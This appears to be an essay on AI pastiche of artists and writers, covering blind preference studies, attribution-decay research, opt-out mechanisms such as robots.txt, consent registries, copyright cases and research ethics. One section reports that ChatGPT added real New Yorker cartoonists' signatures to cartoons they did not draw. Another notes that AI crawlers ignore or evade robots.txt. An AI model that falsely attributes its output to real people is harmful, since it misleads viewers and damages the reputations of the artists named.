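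Chen and colleagues found that respondents judged 77% of their own favourites to be human-made, while other people judged the same pictures human-made only 55% of the time. The gap was about the same for AI-generated and human-made favourites. Ferstler's readers also tended to prefer whichever translation they believed was human, though they identified the machine translation correctly in only 17 of 30 cases.

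People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because it moves them. Chen and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart in the blog's data, where respondents named a favourite after making all their guesses. They found the same link between liking a work and believing a person made it in an earlier poetry experiment, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. The link therefore doesn't depend on guessing first.

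### What the label does

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) ran six experiments with 2,965 participants for *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, before AI images were as familiar as they are now. In one, 119 people rated 28 pictures that the researchers had randomly labelled "AI-made" or "human-made", so any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the label. Pictures labelled AI-made scored lower on every quality, with the largest drops in how expensive and how skilful they seemed. More than 70% of the participants said they couldn't have told the difference without the labels.

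The researchers then showed each group of people only one kind of label, so nobody compared the two. The AI label still lowered ratings of price and skill, but it no longer reliably changed ratings of how colourful or complex the pictures were. Lessing's account of forgery predicts roughly this pattern. The result also suggests that much of the general dislike in the first experiment came from asking people to compare the labels directly.

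Horton and colleagues also found that people rated the same painting, labelled as human-made, as more creative after seeing one labelled as AI-made than after seeing another labelled as human-made. If that holds outside the laboratory, large numbers of openly labelled AI pictures could raise the standing of handmade ones.

Labels matter to Chakrabarty and colleagues' legal argument. In fair use cases, American courts consider how the copying affects the market for the original work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, where authors sued over the training of Meta's language models, Judge Vince Chhabria doubted that AI books would take many sales from well-known authors, because readers look for those authors specifically. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that readers preferred the imitations even when the imitated authors had distinctive voices, and conclude that fine-tuning a model to imitate one author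 should not be fair use.

Their experiment doesn't really test Judge Chhabria's point, because it hid the authors' names. Someone who wants the new Atwood novel wants Atwood to have written it, and a preference between unsigned excerpts isn't evidence against that. The results are more worrying for writers who aren't yet known, and in markets where buyers don't care who the author is. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts could make prominent disclosure of AI a condition of fair use, but they acknowledge that their blind test can't show how much disclosure would help. Readers might still buy an AI-generated book if it were much cheaper.

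### Emptiness after the blind tests

The prose study is strong evidence against the claim that machine pastiche is visibly empty on the page, since trained writers comparing two excerpts with care should have noticed the emptiness. They did notice something wrong with the prompted models, but once the models were fine-tuned, the writers mostly preferred the machine's excerpts. One described the machine as a competent writer who is sometimes funny and "understands irony". The image generators had missed Mureșan's irony, but the language models had whole books to work from and a summary of what to write.

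A critic can still argue that the emptiness appears only at length or after many examples, and the studies of repeated plots give this argument some support. Popularity with readers doesn't count against Jameson's complaint either. A critic can also hold that a work's value depends on how it was made, a claim that a blind test can't count against. But a critic who takes that position can no longer claim that readers will feel the emptiness for themselves. Chen's respondents didn't, and often attributed the AI picture they loved to a human.

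These results are compatible with the low grades the Bucharest artists gave. The artists graded each picture against their own work and intentions, while the readers chose the better of two imitations. A machine's imitation of Atwood could win 80% of its comparisons and still deserve 4 out of 10 from Atwood, if the MFA writers' imitations deserved 3.

The methods also differed. The Bucharest generators were prompted but not fine-tuned, and expert readers also preferred human writing to that of prompted language models. The generators had to produce a new concept, whereas the prose imitators were given the author's own. Horton's experiments suggest that knowing the maker would also have lowered the artists' grades somewhat, particularly for value.

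Familiarity probably explains much of the remaining difference, as it did for the illustrators who worked with Porquet and colleagues. The general readers, who probably knew the authors least well, were the most enthusiastic about the fine-tuned models. An author would be the strictest judge of an imitation of their own prose, but no such author took part in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The closest evidence they cite is a New Yorker essay by Vauhini Vara, in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. A novelist might fail that test and still, once told which text was the machine's, point to a sentence they would never have written.

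## Whether consent to training controls imitation

Artists who refuse training and artists who license it both tend to assume that a model can't imitate someone whose work it wasn't trained on. The fine-tuned prose models fit that assumption, since each was trained on one author's complete works before it outperformed the human imitators. Two image experiments fit it less well. In one, researchers excluded all of certain artists' work from the training data, and the generated images barely changed. In the other, a model trained almost entirely on photographs learned painters' styles from a few dozen examples.

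### Leaving one artist out

Zheng Dai and David Gifford, computer scientists at MIT, published the first experiment in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They wanted to know what an image generator would have produced if it had never seen a particular work. The direct method is to retrain the model without that work and compare the results, but doing this for thousands of works would take thousands of training runs, so earlier researchers had only estimated each work's influence.

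MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how the two researchers avoided retraining. They built each generator from many smaller components and trained each component on a different slice of the data. To remove a picture, they switch off every component that learned from it. For example, if only four of a generator's eight components learned from Turner's paintings, the researchers can run the other four alone to see what the generator would produce without his work.

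Dai and Gifford then compared a generated image with every alternative version of it, each made with a different piece of the training data missing. In one example, the generator had learned from public-domain art by 744 artists, and each alternative left out one of them. They call the distance between the original and the most different alternative the counterfactual radius. A large radius means that at least one artist made a real difference to the image.

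They did this with 24 generators, whose training sets ranged from 256 to 162,770 images. The radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law:

radius ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

Here *n* is the number of training images, and *c* and *k* are positive constants. If *k* were one half, a training set 100 times as large would cut the radius to a tenth. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. To check that switching off components wasn't causing the decay, they also trained 1,282 small models separately and found it there too.

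In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, the image-licensing consultant Paul Melcher highlights tests that removed all of an artist's works from a generator's training data. One generator had learned from 1,336 artworks, and the one closest to its output was a work from the 1400s that may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the generator produced a substantially different image. When everything by the Welsh painter Thomas Jones was removed from the training data of a generator that had learned from 50,000 artworks, the image stayed essentially the same.

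The researchers used only two of the 24 generators to test the removal of whole artists, so this part of the evidence is thin. Commercial models learn from around a billion images, far more than any model in the experiment, so applying the result to them is extrapolation. The trend suggests even less attribution at that size. But Melcher notes that commercial models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million attempts, so a service that made 100 million pictures would produce about 100 near-copies.

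According to MIT's account, the decay persisted in generators that respond to text, but the account mentions no test in which the text named an artist. This is the bigger gap for pastiche, because many users type an artist's name. A request for "a landscape" can draw on every landscape in the data, while a request for one by Greg Rutkowski depends on what the model associates with his name. In 2022 those associations came largely from pictures he had posted and described himself, so without them his name should have had little effect.

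In Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026), Dai discussed a similar case, in which a developer removes all of David Hockney's work but the generator might still make something like *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called such scenarios speculative, but thought this one possible if parodies and other traces of the painting remained in the data. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that an image might still resemble a Picasso after all his work had been removed. That is plausible, because people have reproduced and imitated Picasso's work for a century.

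Dai and Gifford conjecture that this happens because the features a model learns appear redundantly across many training images, so removing one work or one artist leaves plenty of others that teach the same thing. If they are right, the more imitators an artist has, the less a model needs her own pictures to reproduce her style. Glaze, the tool that disguises an artist's style, relies on her own pictures affecting what the model learns, and in its developers' tests they did.

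### Dispensable alone, necessary together

Dai argues that a picture didn't affect an output if the output stays the same without it. If this is true of each picture individually, he sees little sense in attributing the output to any of them. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* calls the finding bad news for artists who sue. A developer might go further and conclude that it owes artists nothing.

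Removing one artist at a time can't show what artists contribute together, so that conclusion doesn't follow. A motion that passes by 500 votes to 244 would still pass if any one supporter stayed home, but it would fail if all 500 did.

In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain in such cases. Contributors join one at a time, and each one's credit is the value they add on joining, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose, for simplicity, that a generator can paint well only if its training data include at least 500 of the 744 artists. Removing one artist from the full set makes no difference, since 743 are enough, so Dai's test would give every artist zero credit. Under Shapley's method, the generator's whole value is credited to the 500th artist in each order. Each artist is equally likely to be the 500th, so each receives 1/744 of the value.

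This reasoning supports a collective licence or levy for artists as a group better than a royalty for each artist on each output. It doesn't prove that the group is owed money, because engineers and caption writers are also necessary, and a novelist doesn't owe royalties to the people who taught her the language. Another difficulty is that the 744 artists' works were all in the public domain. If old paintings are enough to teach a generator to paint, living artists are collectively necessary only for what they have added since, such as current styles of game art and animation. This narrower claim still covers most of the imitation that living artists complain about.

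Measuring a group's contribution is also hard. *GUDA*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, estimates how much a group of training images, such as those in one artistic style, influenced an output. It briefly trains a finished model further to make it unlearn the group, which takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. But Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, write that current attribution methods are too unreliable for real-world use. They work at Sony AI and propose a better method of their own.

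Dai and Gifford also think their results give developers a legal defence. An artist who accuses someone of copying normally has to show that that person had access to her work. According to Melcher, the researchers argue that an unattributable output gives developers a way to refute access. They describe generating many images, measuring each one's radius and keeping only those below a threshold. Gifford presents this as an obligation for the industry, but Melcher thinks the claim needs much more argument.

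Calling this a lack of access is odd when the developer has the painting in its own dataset. The defence also covers only outputs, not the copying that training requires. Dai himself told Yavuz that, if training counts as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is", which he found ironic.

They also found that, in models trained on tens of thousands of images, the training image that looked most like an output was almost never its actual cause. Melcher therefore advises creators to stop building cases on resemblance. This is sound advice for proving which file a model used, but a court still has to compare two pictures to decide whether one reproduces protected parts of the other. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that courts and technologists will have to find other ways of assessing copying.

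### Painters' styles from a model of photographs

For *Opt-In Art* (2024), Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues trained an image generator on about 9 million photographs, after using captions and image-recognition software to filter out paintings, drawings and other art. They checked 10,000 of the remaining photographs by hand and found art in about 70, mostly incidental sculptures and logos. They estimate that a third of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork. For their own generator, they replaced that model's text component, which had learned from pictures, with one that had learned only from language.

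They then fine-tuned the generator separately on each of 17 painters, using 9 to 50 paintings per painter. On the style measure that Somepalli and colleagues developed, where higher means closer, the resulting images scored 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 when it was given only the painter's name. The researchers also showed people reference paintings and asked which of two pictures matched their style better. People chose the fine-tuned model's picture 76% of the time.

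An artist could keep every picture out of every large training set and still be imitated by anyone who had downloaded a few dozen of the pictures. Ren and colleagues similarly conclude that limits on training data may not be enough to protect artistic styles.

Another of their comparisons gives some support to the idea that artists are collectively necessary. StyleAligned applies the style of a reference picture to a new one without further training, so it resembles imitation from a user's upload. It scored 0.47 for style with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the model trained on photographs. People also preferred its Stable Diffusion pictures to those of the fine-tuned photograph model about two times in three. Imitation from an upload therefore seems to need a model trained on a great deal of other people's art, whereas fine-tuning can work with only the artist's own. But Stable Diffusion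 was trained on 600 million images, and part of the drop in score may just reflect the photograph model being smaller and weaker.

### Telling crawlers to stay away

Most ways of refusing AI restrict what it is trained on. The oldest, robots.txt, dates from 1994. It is a text file in which a website's owner lists the parts of the site that crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, should not visit. It works only if the crawlers follow it. To refuse AI training, the owner has to name each crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot.

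*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals. Nearly all (97%) wanted some way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who knew about it and had their own website, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how.

Many artists couldn't have used robots.txt to keep AI crawlers out. The researchers examined 1,182 personal websites of members of two American artists' associations. More than three quarters were on one of eight hosting services, and of these only the paid version of Wix let users edit the file directly. Squarespace offered an option to block AI crawlers, which 17% of the artists there had turned on. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, gave artists no control over the file, though its new owners have since begun blocking AI crawlers themselves.

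Among artists who learned of robots.txt from the survey, 77% doubted that AI companies would obey it. Liu and colleagues tested this on their own websites. The training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta respected the file, but ByteDance's crawler ignored it, as did most of the crawlers that fetch pages when a user asks an AI assistant a question. Hutiri and colleagues cite later studies that found that compliance falls as the instructions become stricter, that many crawlers rarely check the file, and that some disguise themselves as crawlers with fewer restrictions.

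The person who controls a website's robots.txt file sometimes has different interests from the artist. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular websites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker*. Cartoonists whose work appeared on the magazine's website had no say in whether the site blocked GPTBot.

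Newer systems such as TDMRep, a protocol published through the web standards body W3C, let owners refuse more precisely by attaching conditions to a site, a page or a single file. Such notices carry some legal weight in the European Union, where the text and data mining exception does not cover commercial use of works whose owners have reserved their rights. But developers have to look for the notices, which have no effect on copies elsewhere that lack them.

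The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a common vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is the August draft. An owner can answer yes or no to AI training and to search, and silence on either counts as unknown. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies, but a separate agreement can override both. The draft does not reflect a consensus in the working group. Recipients may ignore the preferences, which the draft describes as "not a security mechanism".

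Progress has been slow. The IETF group's public record, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, shows that the group moved a deadline for part of the standard from August 2025 to August 2026. By March, members had removed many of the contentious terms, according to the group's minutes (IETF, 2026).

Hutiri and colleagues describe an earlier version of the standard that let owners express a preference about AI output as well as training and search. The August draft has no category for output, which matters for pastiche. It defines training as using a work to modify a model's learned parameters. This includes fine-tuning a model on an illustrator's drawings, but does not appear to include uploading one of her drawings and asking for more like it.

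### Checking consent at the moment of use

Hutiri and colleagues, the Sony AI researchers who proposed a registry of artists' conditions, would move the decision to when somebody asks for a picture or a song. Their April 2026 paper describes the system in detail. It uses agents, which are AI programs that each do one part of the job.

The first agent reads the user's request and identifies what the user wants and any particular people or works mentioned. The second checks whether anyone holds rights connected with those names, looks them up in the registry and compares the request with the conditions listed there. If the conditions allow the request, the system generates the output and keeps a record so that the artist gets credit and can be paid. Otherwise, the first agent explains the refusal and suggests a request that would be allowed. Artists can limit their consent to certain works,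 uses or periods, withdraw it, and see which requests have involved them.

Their example involves the Canadian musician Grimes, who has let people make songs with an AI version of her voice through a pilot scheme with the companies CreateSafe and TuneCore. A user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. The request fails both because the registry has no entry for the song and because Grimes's entry allows people to combine her voice with their own original material, but not with another artist's work.

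| Request | What the system finds | Result under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice | No entry for the song; Grimes allows only original material | Refused |
| The user's own song in Grimes's voice | Grimes allows it | Generated |
| A dreamy electronic song, with no artist named | Nobody to look up | The system suggests named artists |
| Somebody else's song, uploaded as the user's own, in Grimes's voice | Grimes allows original material | Generated, unless the system recognises the song |

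The last two rows show how much the check depends on users being specific and honest. Hutiri and colleagues treat consent as implicit when users supply original material, which is reasonable for a photograph of their own cat. But a user could upload a living illustrator's drawing and ask for another like it without naming the illustrator. The system would then need to recognise the drawing, and the researchers concede that nobody has established how accurately such checks could work. They also expect people to try to trick the system.

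Because the request names Grimes, payment can be based on that, and nobody has to trace the output back through the training data. This favours musicians and painters whom users already know, and the researchers acknowledge that obscure and marginalised artists may gain little.

Taken literally, a rule of refusing by default would also block imitations of Van Gogh, who has no rights holder to register him. A working registry would need public-domain entries and someone to maintain them. Hutiri and colleagues leave open who should own the registry, how it would work under different countries' laws, and what happens when a songwriter agrees but the singer refuses.

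They say the registry would need the industry's support, and a developer would have a commercial reason not to give it. If one service refuses to imitate an unregistered illustrator, customers can go to another that doesn't check, or download a model like Stable Diffusion and run it at home, where no registry applies. A law could bind the large services but would have much less effect on people using their own computers. The check also does nothing for artists who object to training itself, or to AI in the arts on any terms. Hutiri and colleagues accept this and say such artists still need stronger regulation and labour protections.

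### What the courts are deciding

American courts have not settled what the makers of image generators owe artists. Illustrators filed the first class action against these companies, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in California in January 2023. In February 2026 the judge, William Orrick, still expected to hold the main hearing within a year. His order of 28 September moved it to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The artists had asked for more time, and Stability AI opposed the request.

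At that hearing, the judge will consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. There is no trial date. The copyright claims are against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the American trade mark statute, which among other things forbids falsely suggesting that someone endorses a product.

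Disney and other film studios are also suing Midjourney. Their position is stronger than an illustrator's in one respect, because they own characters, which copyright can protect, and not only a style. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement on how Midjourney must hand over its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney must copy every image and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. Someone at the company must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing.

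The studios will therefore be able to search the data for their films rather than infer from Midjourney's pictures what it contains. Melcher concludes that people need to keep records of training data before training begins, because nobody can recover them from a finished model. The order shows that a court can obtain such records if a company has kept them, but few illustrators could afford the lawyers and experts needed to go through them. Midjourney has asked the court to reject the claim that it is liable for its users' infringement, and that request was still pending.

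Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain. *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (Landymore, 2026) describes the case as largely unsuccessful.

None of these cases has given an individual artist control over her style. The best prospect for that may be an argument that AI imitations harm her market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup rejected the idea that authors could object to competition from AI books, and compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria called that comparison inapt and wrote that a flood of competing works would often decide whether copying was fair use. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had not made that argument or gathered the evidence for it. Melcher expects the Ninth Circuit appeals court to consider the disagreement, and advises artists to collect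 sales figures and hire economists. An illustrator with that evidence could challenge the copying of her pictures on the ground that the imitations took work from her, without having to own the style.

### The cartoonists' signatures

In autumn 2026, after Dolly Parton and Tim Curry had both died, a cartoon of them going to heaven together spread widely online. A Parton fan had made it with ChatGPT, but the signature of the *New Yorker* cartoonist Brendan Loper, "BLOPER", was in the corner, so his friends and fans asked him about it.

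The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists' Styles* (2026) reports that Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab found ChatGPT adding the signatures of several *New Yorker* artists, including Emily Flake, Harry Bliss and Joe Dator, to cartoons they did not draw. The Greek magazine LiFO's *Το ChatGPT βάζει πραγματικές υπογραφές σκιτσογράφων του New Yorker σε σκίτσα* (2026) reports that more than 15 cartoonists were affected. OpenAI restricted some prompts after Nieman Lab asked about them, but the signatures kept appearing.

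Loper already knew that AI companies were using his work for training, but he minded the signature more. "I'm not a territorial person, but my name is my name," he said, according to Landymore. The law similarly lets anyone draw a deadpan office joke with a caption underneath, but signing it with Loper's name misleads people about who made it. That may give him a claim under trade mark or publicity law, particularly if someone uses the cartoon commercially. British law also gives people a right not to have a work falsely attributed to them.

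Names are also easier to check for than styles. A developer could have software read any text in a finished picture, compare it with a list of artists' signatures, such as "BLOPER", and remove a match. No similar list could capture how Loper draws a face. The software would have to check the picture rather than just the prompt, because a user can ask for a *New Yorker* cartoon without naming a cartoonist. Hutiri's registry would have the same difficulty, since it would look up the magazine rather than the cartoonist, and the magazine's publisher might well agree to the imitation.

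The signatures also cast doubt on the idea that outputs have no traceable source. A model could learn the look of a magazine cartoon from hundreds of artists, and leaving out any one of them might make little difference. But it is hard to see where it could have learned to write "BLOPER" except from Loper's cartoons and copies of them.

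## Using artists' works in research

Dinu and colleagues, researchers in Bucharest, asked twelve artists before having ChatGPT imitate their work. They also named and thanked all twelve and let them judge the results. Nobody asked Brendan Loper before ChatGPT began signing his name, and an illustrator whose pictures end up in a commercial training set is not asked, named, thanked or invited to judge the results either.

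What the artists agreed to is less clear, because neither paper sets out terms. In March 2026 the researchers wrote that the artists had lent their works "for this research", which was an experiment with ChatGPT. In July, Dinu and colleagues wrote "for research purposes", which could cover almost any later study.

### What a loan of images covers

An image file stays wherever somebody has copied it. Anyone who agreed to an experiment with ChatGPT must have expected the researchers to upload the images, but what OpenAI could do with them afterwards depended on the type of account. OpenAI has trained on material from personal accounts unless the user switches this off, while it has kept material from business accounts out of training by default. Dinu and colleagues don't report which kind they used. They state that they respected the software's licences and agreements, but those terms mainly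 cover obligations between the company and its customer, and the artists were not party to them.

Publication is more straightforward. The March paper prints works by Ion Grigorescu, Tom Chamberlain and Philip Patkowitsch beside the imitations, as an artist lending work to a study would expect. By July the project had 144 pastiches, and the researchers don't explain who may use them or for how long.

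The researchers then repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini, sending the same images to a second company. The artists graded Gemini's pictures too, so they knew about the second experiment and cooperated with it. But the July paper doesn't mention asking them again before the upload. An artist who objected to Google in particular could have refused to grade the pictures, but Google would already have had the images.

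### Grigorescu's painting in Patkowitsch's pastiche

After ChatGPT had made pastiches of several artists' works, its pastiche of an untitled piece by Patkowitsch included a version of Grigorescu's painting *Măriuca*. Dinu and colleagues did not expect this and don't explain it. Most likely, the researchers uploaded both works in one conversation, or ChatGPT carried something over from an earlier one, as its memory feature allows. Training is an unlikely cause because companies do not retrain a model between uploads.

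Grigorescu had agreed to let a machine imitate *Măriuca* and to judge the imitation himself. He had no reason to expect his painting to appear in an imitation of another artist. Patkowitsch had to judge how far he recognised his own style in a picture that also contained Grigorescu's work. The paper prints the picture as a pastiche after Patkowitsch, though his permission could cover only his own contribution.

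Neither artist could have set conditions on ChatGPT mixing their works, because nobody had foreseen it. The researchers could have made mixing much less likely by starting a fresh session for each work with the memory switched off. That would also have improved the experiment, since a mixed pastiche is a poor test of how well ChatGPT imitates either artist.

### Other ways to get the works

Researchers can avoid the question of permission by using only works whose copyright has expired, as Dai and Gifford did with 744 artists. Since 2019, EU law has also given no new copyright to faithful photographs of such works. But dead artists can't judge imitations of their styles, and a model's training data usually includes countless reproductions of a famous dead painter's work. Results for Van Gogh are therefore weak evidence about a living illustrator with a modest following. Dinu and colleagues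 plan to move on to much-imitated pictures, including the *Mona Lisa*, Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and Andy Warhol's *Campbell's Soup Cans*. Warhol's work is still in copyright because he died in 1987.

Many studies of style use WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art from which researchers have compiled a collection of about 80,000 pictures. Somepalli and colleagues took the 1,119 artists in their experiment from WikiArt. The website includes both old paintings and works still in copyright, which it shows in low resolution under a claim of fair use. The researchers who compiled the collection limit it to non-commercial research, but they do not own the paintings, and the limit doesn't mean that any living painter agreed to take part.

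LAION, the German non-profit that built the collection Stable Diffusion's makers drew on, works at a scale where asking everyone for permission is impossible. Its largest dataset has 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an image and a description of it. The images stay on the websites where LAION found them. LAION released the dataset under a Creative Commons licence, which does not cover the images. Hutiri and colleagues cite a study of CommonPool, a similar research dataset, that found hundreds of millions of items carrying copyright notices or requests not to scrape them.

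For their test of literary imitation, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the 30 living authors' complete works as ebooks, which avoided the kind of piracy that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. They don't report asking any of the authors for permission. Each author would have earned the royalty on one copy of each book, while the writers who imitated them earned $75 an excerpt.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o happens on OpenAI's computers, so the researchers also had to send the text of the books to OpenAI, which authors are suing over its use of books. The researchers don't say whether the ebooks had digital locks. American law generally forbids breaking such locks, but since 2021 an exemption has let university researchers do so for text and data mining, under some conditions.

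### What the law allows without asking

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns and trends (quoted in Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations, museums and libraries copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Artists cannot opt out of this exception, and contract terms that forbid such copying are unenforceable. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for profit, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right.

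British law has allowed copying for computer analysis since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. It also makes contract terms against such copying unenforceable. But a researcher who passes the copy to somebody else needs the copyright owner's permission, and uploading a picture to ChatGPT looks very much like passing it on.

American law has no rule specifically for data mining. Courts decide case by case whether a use is fair, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user copied and the effect on the work's market.

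| Rule | Who may copy | Can the artist refuse? | Main difficulty for a study of pastiche |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations, museums and libraries, for scientific research | No | Making pastiches may not count as mining |
| EU, Article 4 | Anybody with lawful access | Yes | The same, and researchers must respect refusals |
| UK exception | Anybody with lawful access, for non-commercial research | No | Passing the copy to an AI company needs permission |
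| US fair use | Anybody whose use a court would find fair | Refusal doesn't settle the matter | Nobody can be sure of the answer in advance |

Measuring the distance between two pictures easily fits the European definition. Generating a new picture fits less well, because the result is a picture rather than information about the original. The Bucharest researchers could reply that they generated the pictures only to obtain the grades and distances, which are information. Even if a court accepted this, both European exceptions would cover only copying, not publication. To publish the pastiches, researchers might rely on a separate exception in EU law for "caricature, parody or pastiche".

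In the American study, the academic purpose favours the researchers, since the statute names scholarship and research among its examples of fair use. The likely effect on the market also favours them, because the 30 fine-tuned models each wrote one excerpt for the study. The researchers also checked that the excerpts did not reproduce the books, and found an overlap with the original passages of between 0.16 and 0.23, where 1 would mean an identical sequence of words. But they copied entire books, and the books were highly creative works. Both facts weigh against them.

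A research purpose does not guarantee fair use either. In 1994 an appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their own files. A university has a better case than an oil company, but Chakrabarty and colleagues made theirs a little awkward by proposing that fine-tuning a model on one author's works should not be fair use if people use the model "to create outputs that emulate the author's works", as their own study did. They presumably meant books for sale, and the proposal would be clearer if they had said so.

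### Kneschke v. LAION

In the main European case about a research dataset, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his photographs, which he had put online through a picture agency. In 2021 LAION downloaded the agency's preview and used software to check whether the picture matched its description. They matched, so LAION kept the link and the description for its dataset.

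The Hamburg regional court dismissed his claim in September 2024, and the higher regional court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), published by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, reproduces the federal court's account of the appeal judgment. The appeal judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but decided that both German mining exceptions, which put Articles 3 and 4 into national law, allowed the copying.

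The judges held that building the dataset counted as research because it was a methodical way of producing knowledge. It did not matter that commercial developers could use the dataset, because it was open to everyone. This is generous to LAION, since an association that supplies the AI industry receives the same protection as a university laboratory that keeps its copies to itself, as long as the association is non-commercial.

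Kneschke also lost on the general exception, although his agency's website had banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". German law requires refusals for online works to be machine-readable. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the judges considered the agency's notice insufficient because software in 2021 could not have understood its ordinary language, and because it did not explicitly mention data mining. Language models can now read such notices, so the same one might succeed against a download made today. It would still not stop a research organisation relying on Article 3.

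Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the question was whether it was justified. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, which requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining because it yields the information that the picture and text match. Koch also raised the possibility of referring questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision.

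The case concerns only the making of a dataset, and European judges disagree about training. In November 2025 a Munich court, LG München I (2025), held that the German exception covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during the training itself. It also held that a model which has memorised a text contains a copy of it. Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, later took a more permissive view in a dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google. He thinks the mining exception generally allows the use of protected works to train language models, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. He also considers the training questions hypothetical in that case and described some of his views on such matters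 as provisional.

Lawful access has been a firmer limit. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich court rejected the music generator Suno's defence because Suno had got round YouTube's restrictions on downloading. A university that relies on lawful access should expect the same objection if it bypasses a paywall. For now, the safest approach in Europe is to measure pictures that the university could lawfully view and keep the copies within the university. Fine-tuning a model on an artist's work is riskier.

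### Why ethics boards rarely consider the works

Universities set up ethics boards to protect people from researchers, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. US rules still reflect that purpose and define a human subject as a living person whom researchers deal with directly or whose identifiable private information they use. Margaret Atwood was not a subject of the literary study, because published novels are not private and the researchers did not have to speak to her. The rules also tell boards to disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, which would include any sales that authors lose because the technique works.

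The University of Michigan's review board approved the literary study, and its approval covered the human participants. The writers and general readers all gave informed consent and were paid. A participant paid about $15 to compare excerpts for an hour had protections that the board did not have to extend to an author whose life's work was used to train a model.

In Bucharest the artists took part as judges, so a review board could have asked how the researchers would treat their comments and grades. Their images would normally have been a matter for whoever handles copyright at the university. A copyright adviser considers whether the use is lawful and may never ask whether the artist would mind. Conferences do little to address this. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors about the licences of the datasets they use, but a dataset's licence usually comes from its compiler,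 and LAION's licence can't grant permission on the photographers' behalf.

### The case for not asking

People who study art have never needed the artist's agreement. Critics quote novels they dislike, and scholars count how often a novelist uses certain words, without asking permission. If artists could veto studies, they could block unwelcome findings, and so could film studios and artists' estates.

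Asking artists for consent can also bias a study's results. Three of the seven illustrators whom Porquet and colleagues approached declined, and the four who took part were probably more comfortable with the technology. The same would happen with novelists, and a study of only willing authors would show how well a model imitates those who don't mind being imitated. The literary study's result is useful to authors in court because the researchers chose whom to imitate.

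Open datasets have also helped artists. Hito Steyerl could find photographs of herself in LAION's data because anyone can search it, whereas OpenAI does not list its training images. Requiring permission for every picture would have ended LAION, while the commercial collections would have remained and become harder to examine.

These arguments are strongest for research that measures existing works and releases only results that could not replace them, such as a table of word frequencies in novels.

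### The case for asking

Research on machine pastiche often produces the kind of imitation that artists object to. Chakrabarty and colleagues built 30 models that wrote like particular living people, and published a method that others can follow at low cost. By contrast, a scholar who reads all of Atwood's novels has not built something that can produce more pages in her voice. When researchers do what commercial imitators do, a good motive is a weak reason to skip the question of consent.

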